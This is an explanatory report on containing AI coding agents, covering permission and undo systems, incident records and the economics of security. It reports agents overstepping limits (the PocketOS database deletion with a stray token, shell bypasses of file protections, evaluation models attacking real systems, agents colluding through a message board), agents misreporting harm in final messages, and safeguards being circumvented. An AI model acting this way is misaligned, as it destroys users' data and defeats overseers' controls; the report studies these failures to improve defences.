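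The same test included a reviewer that judged every action, with no permission limits behind it. With this reviewer, the agent completed 42.0% of tasks, 7.0% of attacks succeeded, and the work took twice as long as with ToolFence. Narrow permissions did slightly better in this direct comparison, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not include in their tests of their own reviewers. But ToolFence's designers ran the test, and the best result came from using both, with permissions handling routine actions and a reviewer handling exceptions. Codex offers a similar combination when a user turns on Auto-review inside its sandbox.

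### Permission for one exact operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing permissions more finely will never be enough. A bank could offer a permission to transfer up to $500, but not one to transfer a quarter of whatever the balance is at another bank. The paper's system, PAuth, uses the user's request itself as the permission.

In one example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the request into code, then works out from the code which calls to expect. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure. Chase then accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301 or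 pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls with errors such as a wrong amount, a wrong tool or a skipped condition. PAuth accepted every ordinary task without prompting the user and asked for the user's approval on every wrong call. These prompts would be rare and specific, but a user who approves everything would approve the wrong calls too.

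The result also rests on some big assumptions. Every service has to run a language model and receive the text of the user's request. The user has to review each request carefully before signing it, and the request has to be unambiguous. Ambiguity was a problem in Ji and colleagues' tests of Claude Code's reviewer, which did badly mainly on requests that didn't state their limits. PAuth can't predict values that depend on a document's contents, so Alice's to-do list would lead to a series of prompts unless the agent rewrote the request in detail and the user confirmed it.

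MiniScope is less demanding because it uses permissions that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it calculates a minimal set of OAuth scopes for the agent's plan and prompts the user to approve it. There may be more than one minimal set. Google lists the scopes that would authorize each function in 517 of its APIs, and when there are several, it leaves the choice to the developer.

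### Labeling tools by how powerful they are

A much easier option for a builder is to tell the agent how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models and 544 simulated tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). The agent could use every tool, unlike in systems such as AgenTRIM, which hides unneeded tools at each step.

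In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. Three tools did this through the normal personnel process. Three others were more powerful and bypassed that process, for example by writing directly to the database. Any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would work. The labels gave each tool a type and a cost, such as "administer, cost 8/10".

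The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent was told | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about privilege | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

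The labels halved the rate of premature choices, but mostly because the agent tried all three ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one, when it could have retried an ordinary tool instead. Combining the labels with the instruction worked best, since the instruction told the agent to retry. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time didn't help any of the models, so the information about privilege made the difference.

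Errors seem to cause much of the problem. Two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6–8% of tasks when nothing failed, but when the ordinary tools failed at first, they turned to a powerful one prematurely in 57–63%. Similarly, the agent in the cloud-key example starts looking for another key when its login expires.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a premature choice in 1.5% of tasks without any labels. But it completed only about 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors to the user. A cautious employer may want that behavior, but this kind of behavioral guardrail also reduces the number of tasks completed.

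Even with labels and an instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks. If its credentials hadn't allowed powerful tools, the rate would have been zero. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels to supplement enforcement. An attacker who can edit tool descriptions could also write false labels.

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, would add the enforcement. An agent would start with little access and draw on a limited budget to get more, and the extra access would expire automatically. Extra access would use up more of the budget as the agent came closer to holding a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a design and leave open how well it would work.

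### YoloFS: letting the agent act and then undo

All of these systems decide whether to allow an action before it happens. Zhong and colleagues, whose comparison of coding harnesses was part of a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, built YoloFS, which instead lets the agent make most file changes but keeps them reversible. YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files.

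YoloFS first stages every change. If the agent deletes a file, its later commands no longer see the file, but the real one stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can decide whether to keep them.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can reverse a mistaken undo, and the user can see what went wrong.

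Undo can't help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user for permission on first access to files outside the project. For example, if the agent builds a program with a malicious component that tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses the build and asks about that file. It denies access if no one answers. The prompt names the file rather than the command, so one answer covers every command that might touch it. Approval rules for commands are harder to reuse because Codex wrapped even simple file operations in commands of up to 330 characters in the tests.

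Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation or a cleanup script that deleted more than it should. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it.

In the other three, Claude Code detected the changes but treated them as part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, and two other programs reset configuration files. YoloFS still held these changes back for the user's review. But a program stood in for the user in these tests, so we can't tell how often a real person would have caught them. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot, whereas a real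 build can change thousands of files.

The agent caught most of the damage by its own judgment, but only because it could see what each command had done and reverse it. Caper, which runs a command in a container before a reviewer judges it, also depends on combining undo with behavioral guardrails.

YoloFS cost little on 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder:

| Product | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
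|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex did just as well with its ordinary sandbox, so YoloFS's advantage is letting users undo changes rather than showing them fewer prompts. YoloFS barely slowed the computer. In a test of repeatedly changing and building the Linux kernel, it added only 3.5 seconds, which it spent saving more than 100,000 files at the end. However, each of the 112 tasks was a single operation, so the results are of little use for predicting interruptions during a long session. YoloFS also runs only on Linux.

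### Checkpoints and what they miss

Developers already have several ways to undo file changes, but each has gaps:

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Files that the developer has saved in the project's history | Unsaved work, files that Git ignores and anything outside the project |
| Claude Code's undo | Edits to files on the user's computer | Changes to databases and other remote systems |
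| Disk snapshots | A whole disk or selected folders | Nothing on the disk, but restoring one can erase the user's own recent work |
| YoloFS | Every file change the agent's commands make | Effects outside the computer and secrets the agent has read |
| A cloud provider's delayed deletion | Deleted data, for a limited time | Stolen data and the outage before recovery |

Git is the most common way to recover code, and Anthropic relies on it when letting Claude Code edit project files without review. But developers often tell Git to ignore files that contain passwords or large amounts of data, which may be the hardest to replace. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent could delete. Codex and Zed guard against this by making the folder read-only for sandboxed commands.

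Disk snapshots cover more, but they don't separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. A developer who restores an hour-old snapshot to undo an agent's mistake may also lose an hour of her own work. The disk also has to use a storage format that supports snapshots, and switching to one means moving all the existing files.

### Actions that can't be undone

Restoring a checkpoint cannot take back a secret the agent has already sent. The owner can cancel a leaked password, but not a leaked medical record. A sent email may have been read within seconds, and recovering a payment may require the recipient's cooperation. Builders have three partial substitutes for undo in cases like these.

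Delaying an action leaves time to cancel it. An email program could hold each message for ten minutes, and a bank could hold a transfer until the next day. This helps only if someone checks during that time. Agents often work while their users are away, so a mistaken email could still go out after the delay. Delays also don't work for some urgent tasks.

With drafts, the agent writes the message or fills in the payment form, and the user sends it. This is a kind of approval prompt, but better than most because the user can read the finished text, as in code review. It would work well for a few important messages a day. If the agent wrote fifty, the user would probably start sending them unread.

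A compensating action offsets the harm afterward, such as by refunding a mistaken charge or replacing a leaked key. It doesn't erase the original action, so a customer who received someone else's bill has still seen it. The agent's records also need to be good enough for someone to work out what to fix.

Builders can also limit how many irreversible actions an agent takes. ToolFence, for example, permits a payment only once. Parkinson and colleagues describe another 2026 design, the Irreversibility Budget, in which each action reduces an allowance according to the loss that would remain after recovery. A limit like this can't prevent the first bad payment, but it can stop an agent from making many more.

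### From prototypes to products

The documented defaults of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed don't include a CaMeL-style planner, a new set of permissions for each task, or a filesystem like YoloFS. Some products have similar features. Claude Code on the web lets the agent push code only to the branch set for its task, and in auto mode with the sandbox on, network access can last for a single command. The Model Context Protocol also recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more as needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*.

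The prototypes' own designers did most of the integration with products. Zhong and colleagues made YoloFS work with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, and Shi and colleagues tested Progent with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents. This work isn't evidence that a builder has adopted either system. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let people challenge it later.

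Builders have some good reasons to wait. CaMeL also needs someone to write policies for what data may go where. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any policies, because their choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. Their figures therefore exclude the extra protection and the extra refusals that a company's own policies would bring.

Most of these tests also use attacks that don't closely match the problems builders see in practice. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, while AgentDojo measures prompt injection. Narrow permissions should help with honest mistakes too, since PAuth stops a wrong amount whatever caused it, but few of these tests measure this. Researchers have also mostly simulated the users, so the tests don't show whether people would answer a few specific prompts more carefully than many vague ones.

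The biggest gap for coding agents is the shell. AgentDojo's tools have separate fields, such as recipient and amount, that a policy can check individually. But a rule about the text of a shell command has the same problem as the command filters in today's harnesses. YoloFS avoids this problem by controlling files instead of commands, but it can't control what a command does to a cloud account. A coding agent that works on both local files and cloud accounts would need a filesystem like YoloFS on the developer's computer and narrow credentials for the cloud. None of these studies tested the two together.

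## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe problems that real users ran into, while benchmarks test agents on problems that researchers thought of. Some reports also show which safeguards those users lacked, had turned off or had misunderstood. But the reports may be biased, because many of the people who write them have just lost something and others have a product to defend.

### The PocketOS deletion

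PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
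2. Without asking, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a key that would let it do this and found an API token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete storage, which Crane says nobody at the company knew.
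5. The agent sent one delete request, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27, Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

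When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. One of them, as the agent quoted it, banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, though a careful reader would have seen that the rule's purpose applied to it too. The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes it afterward and can make it plausible whatever happened.

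### The founder's account and the host's

Crane blames Cursor for relying on written rules that its agent ignored, but blames Railway more. Crane demands that deletions require a confirmation the agent can't complete by itself, that customers be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource, and that backups be stored separately from the original data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on most of the sequence of events but differs on tokens and backups.

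Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, and PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Railway's narrower tokens limited which projects a program could reach, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. A token created to manage the production site's domains could probably still have been used to delete that site's storage.

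Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters such as a data center failure, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. A backup that the customer can't see or restore is much less useful right after a deletion, even if it saves the data within days.

Railway also had a safeguard against volume deletion, but it covered only the dashboard. Railway kept a volume for 48 hours after someone deleted it there, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume deleted on April 13, a Railway employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

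### Which single change would have helped most

Several changes could each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at the mismatch and asks | Anthropic and Cursor | No deletion |
| No powerful token in files the agent can read | PocketOS | No deletion, unless the agent finds another key |
| A token that can only change domains | Railway, by offering one | No deletion |
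| A sandbox that blocks connections to Railway | Cursor or PocketOS | No deletion, unless someone approves an exception |
| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's session | Railway | No deletion, if the person recognizes the volume |
| A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Railway | A short outage |
| Separate backups that the customer can restore | Railway or PocketOS | An outage and the loss of the newest data |

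A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion most reliably, because Railway would have rejected the request whatever the agent's reasons. But the 48-hour delay would have been the easiest change to make. Railway had already built it, could apply it to every customer at once, and didn't need anyone at PocketOS to foresee the problem. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the delay would have been more than long enough.

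The delay covers only whole volumes, though. An agent that logs in to a database and deletes the tables leaves the volume in place, so Railway has no deleted volume to restore. After one customer lost data this way and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases "two very different scenarios".

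Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions whether Cursor's sandbox was on or whether anyone had approved the command, so we can't tell whether PocketOS had turned off containment or containment had failed. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, asking why anyone gave an agent production credentials. By Crane's account, nobody meant to; the company had left a key for domains in a file the agent could read.

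Incidents like the one at PocketOS still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Counting causes in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues looked for common causes in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. A report could have more than one cause:

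- the harness: 218 reports (75%)
- the model: 168 (58%)
- the user's review of actions: 105 (36%)

Of the reports of model failures, 130 involved a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked the model to archive. In 56, the model didn't follow the user's instructions, and in 28 of these the harness had dropped the instructions when it shortened a long conversation. Only 21 involved prompt injection.

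The most common specific safeguard failure, in 77 reports, was a bypass through the shell. The harness would block the agent's file tool from reading a protected file, and the agent would then read the file with a shell command.

The higher count for the harness doesn't mean containment matters more than the model's behavior. A harness counts as a cause when it fails to stop a mistake, and with hindsight one can easily think of a barrier that would have stopped almost any mistake. Also, 83 of the reports describe flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm, and people who look for such flaws probably find more in harnesses than in models.

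Forty-one reports describe sandboxes that didn't fit the work. Some blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. Others let the agent delete project files or leak credentials it could reach from inside the sandbox. Because the 41 reports include both kinds, a builder can't use the total to decide whether to make its sandbox stricter or looser.

Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could assess the location of the damage, 42% involved harm outside the project folder: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. A sandbox that lets commands write only inside the project, as Codex's does, could have prevented much of the damage to system and user files, which made up 29% of the cases. Protecting secrets would also require limits on reading or on network access. The other 58% of cases happened inside the project, where the agent needs to be able to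 write, so a way to undo changes would have been more useful. YoloFS was built for that reason. Users could recover easily in only 31% of the cases with a known outcome. In 40%, they permanently lost some or all of the data or couldn't reverse the effect, as with a leaked key.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work, 326 of which they rated high or critical. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software, tasks that often require changing a working system. The share of severe failures probably reflects what people choose to report as much as how agents behave, since few people write up a mistake that took ten seconds to fix. Zhong and colleagues also took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub issues, so adding the two counts could count some incidents twice.

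### Demonstrated attacks and actual losses

Researchers who study agent security spend much of their time on prompt injection, and at first glance the incident record supports them. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, classified 199 incidents by the cause closest to the agent's decision. Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, came far ahead of everything else. But among the 72 incidents that harmed someone in practice, they almost disappear:

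| Cause | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instructions | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 |
| Going beyond the task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| Disregarding an instruction | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

"Unchecked authority" means the agent could take a serious action that would normally need confirmation, a limit or a narrower permission. In one such case, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories from employees' accounts. "Wrong target" means the agent acted on the wrong database or folder, or used the wrong recipient or amount.

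The two columns differ because 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker. An injection detector would have had nothing to detect in those 62, but narrower access could have prevented many of them or reduced the damage.

Wang and colleagues may understate the role of broad access because they assign each incident only one cause. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they label the incident "wrong target" however powerful the agent's key was. The PocketOS incident would probably get that label too, although the token's broad access mattered at least as much as the agent's guess.

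The Agent Incident Registry also separates actual harm from demonstrations. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 events disclosed from 2022 to 2026:

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in practice | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
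| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends on how many demonstrations researchers published, so it doesn't measure how dangerous agents are. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

Attackers play a much larger part in this registry. They account for 44 of the 81 harmful events in which an agent acted, compared with 34 failures without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found an attacker in only 10 of 72 incidents. The difference probably comes largely from what each group counted. The registry includes people who misuse agents to attack others, while Wang and colleagues left out incidents with a malicious owner and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Their figures are more relevant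 to a company worried about its own agent, but they don't justify ignoring attackers, who have a strong incentive to conceal thefts.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A report may be wrong about the cause of an incident, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline tests, in 108 versions. Most versions had a control with the same task but without the hazard named in the report.

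One scenario recreates an incident from July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In the scenario, the agent has to fix a bug in a demo application. The project's tests share a database with the live site, so running them to check the fix wipes 1,206 production records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

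Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. The control rate is low partly because Wang and colleagues designed those sessions so that even a reckless agent couldn't cause the harm. The 18–33% rate is more informative. Careful model training hadn't removed these mistakes, but giving the tests their own database did.

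The situation explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and the choice among the five models explained only 2%. The 2% figure understates how much models matter, because the five were fairly similar. Better models do make fewer of these mistakes. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five did. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested later on 63 of the versions, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15–35% for the five.

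Wang and colleagues also tried safeguards from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. In some cases they then altered the test to get around the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm, by model | After altering the test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels on untrusted text or a model that monitors actions | 0–28% | Too few sessions to compare |
| Allowlists, blocklists, scoped credentials and spending caps | 2–5% | 10–43% |
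| Tracking where data came from | 0% | 0–17% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0% | Not tested |

The allowlists and similar checks often failed after the change because they were based on the form of an action. For example, one blocked only the web addresses on a list and let the agent fetch the same data from an unlisted address. Filters that match the text of shell commands have the same weakness. Because the results combine such checks with scoped credentials, they don't show how well scoped credentials work alone.

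The perfect score for confirmation also overstates how well approval prompts work, because the simulated user never got tired and approved only what the task required. Even with this user, one model finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense.

The best behavioral safeguard gave the agent information that it lacked. Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would wipe the production database. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions on incidents that it usually repeated. The other models all improved but still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67–80%. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the note, and a person who knows that the tests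 share the live database could just give the tests a separate one.

### Controls that people misread

A control can work as its designers intended and still fail the user who relies on it. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in which an agent crossed a boundary that the user had relied on, or a control such as a stop button failed. They divide as follows:

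- In 17, the control existed and worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered.
- In 5, the user treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it.
- In 5, the user didn't know that the agent or tool could do something at all.
- In 3, the user understood an enforced control correctly and it failed.

One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder of a project, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its file-reading tool. The agent edited the files through the shell instead, so it never received the rules, and it corrupted a file. The damage spread to the version history and the backups before the user noticed it days later.

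A developer using Gemini CLI wrote 14 rules to block dangerous commands, including deleting git branches, and checked that the program listed them all as active. The agent twice deleted a branch anyway, because the program didn't apply the rules to shell commands.

In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage, and no user noticed before the action began. Stopping the agent didn't always help. When one Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits, the agent stopped editing but then ran a destructive git command to reverse them, without checking for unsaved work.

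Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so 17 out of 30 isn't an estimate of how common unclear controls are. The examples do show that shipping containment isn't enough, because the user also has to know which tools a rule covers. Most of these users were experienced developers.

### When isolation was missing

Anthropic's own security tests are the best counterexample to the idea that containment is more dependable than relying on a model's behavior. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model runs without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's products because the tests are meant to measure what it can do. The tests are safe only if their environment is sealed.

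On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left some test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access. In a September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January.

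Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

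Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Failed containment made the harm possible, but a well-behaved model would have stopped anyway. Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they reasonably thought they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and ignored strong evidence that they were not in a simulation.

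Behavioral guardrails would have helped in the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two, and the filters that Claude Fable 5 uses against cyberattacks would have blocked all three. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation misled it. Anthropic hides the acting agent's prose from auto mode's reviewer to avoid this kind of persuasion.

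In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, who draw on an investigation by the evaluation group METR, some agents given impossible tasks had found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

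Wang and colleagues recreated the first part of this with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 asked for help on it. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In a separate run, 39 of 50 agents messaged other agents despite a rule against it. Keeping the messaging service out of the agents' environment would be safer than telling them not to use it, but the builder has to know it is there.

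In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it a connection, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An agent that needs the internet for its task can't be completely isolated, so either its behavior or a narrower limit on its access has to prevent the harm.

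### What the reports leave out

Incident reports almost never include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. If 50 users of each of two products report a deletion, but one product ran 10 million sessions and the other 1 million, the second product's rate of reported deletions is ten times higher. Zhong and colleagues' collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. These counts can't show whether Codex's default sandbox made it safer, because the products differ in how many users they have and how often those users report incidents.

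Anthropic's disclosure is unusual in giving the total number of test runs reviewed. The first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because most of the runs may never have had a working connection. If so, the rate among those that did would be much higher. A later, broader search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious as these four, but nearly all of those transcripts came from other kinds of work.

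Incident reports are even less likely to record safeguards that worked. When a sandbox stops a deletion, the developer sees an error message and carries on. Kumar and colleagues couldn't determine what happened to the safeguards in 390 of their 487 records, and they warn that people seldom report controls that worked. Incident reports therefore can't be used to calculate a sandbox's success rate.

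Some harm goes unnoticed for months or forever. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database for large companies at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The setup should have cost about $30. A spending cap would have prevented this, but a sandbox wouldn't have, since the developer had asked for the services. The two companies that Anthropic reached after its first review hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Theft is especially likely to stay hidden, which may be one reason so few harmful prompt injections are on record.

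The reports also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. A broadcaster's investigation found that human error caused the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show, which a headline had blamed on an AI agent. The press report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date of the PocketOS deletion as Friday, April 25, but April 25 was a Saturday. Agents' own accounts are even less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

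Incident reports are least useful for judging whether people would have kept a better safeguard on. A token with narrow permissions might have protected PocketOS, but only if someone had created it and kept using it when the next task needed more access. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push people to turn the sandbox off. Such cases don't show how often people turn off controls, because those who do so without harm have nothing to report, and neither do those who leave the controls on.

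## Commercial incentives and responsibility for losses

When an agent deletes a company's data, the agent's builder usually loses much less than the company does. Builders therefore have a commercial reason to accept more risk than their customers would. Most of the theory behind this comes from older research on computer security, and it can be partly tested against the contracts that builders now offer.

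### Security and who bears the loss

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

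Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers if it fails. With agents, several companies may be able to prevent a failure without suffering from it. Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS and its customers had to rebuild the bookings.

Anderson also explains why software companies often leave security for later. Many products become more valuable as more people use them, so a company gains a lot by reaching the market first and attracting developers to its product. Strict security makes those developers' work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights or needed equally powerful services, so the controls often did nothing. An agent builder faces a similar choice with connectors to outside services. If it insisted on narrow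 credentials, it would probably have fewer connectors to offer than a rival that accepted any credentials.

### What buyers can't see

Customers could correct this by paying more for safer agents, but only if they could tell which ones were safer. Anderson applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to security products. Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. At first, buyers will pay the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to $1,000.

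A trial of an agent can mislead a buyer in much the same way. Suppose an agent causes serious harm in one task out of 1,000. A buyer who tries it on 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious harm. The buyer will immediately notice if a safer agent finishes ten fewer of those tasks, and may well choose the riskier one.

Documentation is often no help. Staufer and colleagues found no information for more than half of the safety fields in their index of 30 agents. Outside evaluations could help, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays for them. Under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, vendors pay for their own evaluations and can look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. Anthropic paid for the injection tests in which auto mode did so well, though it didn't see the scenarios in advance.

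### When ignoring security advice makes sense

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are often being rational, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. In one example, an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim loses ten hours. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

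The same calculation suggests that reading every approval prompt may not be worth a developer's time. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and takes five seconds to read each one properly. Over 250 working days, that comes to about 35 hours. If 5% of developers approve a destructive command each year and each loses 100 hours to it, catching every such command would save the average developer five hours a year. With these invented numbers, the risk would have to be seven times higher to justify the time spent reading.

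Creating a new key for every task is also hard to justify, because at five minutes per key and one task per working day, it takes about 21 hours a year. A read-only key for a job that the agent repeats every morning takes five minutes to create and only has to be created once. A default sandbox takes none of the user's time until it blocks something. Herley's argument therefore applies more to precautions that need constant effort than to containment in general.

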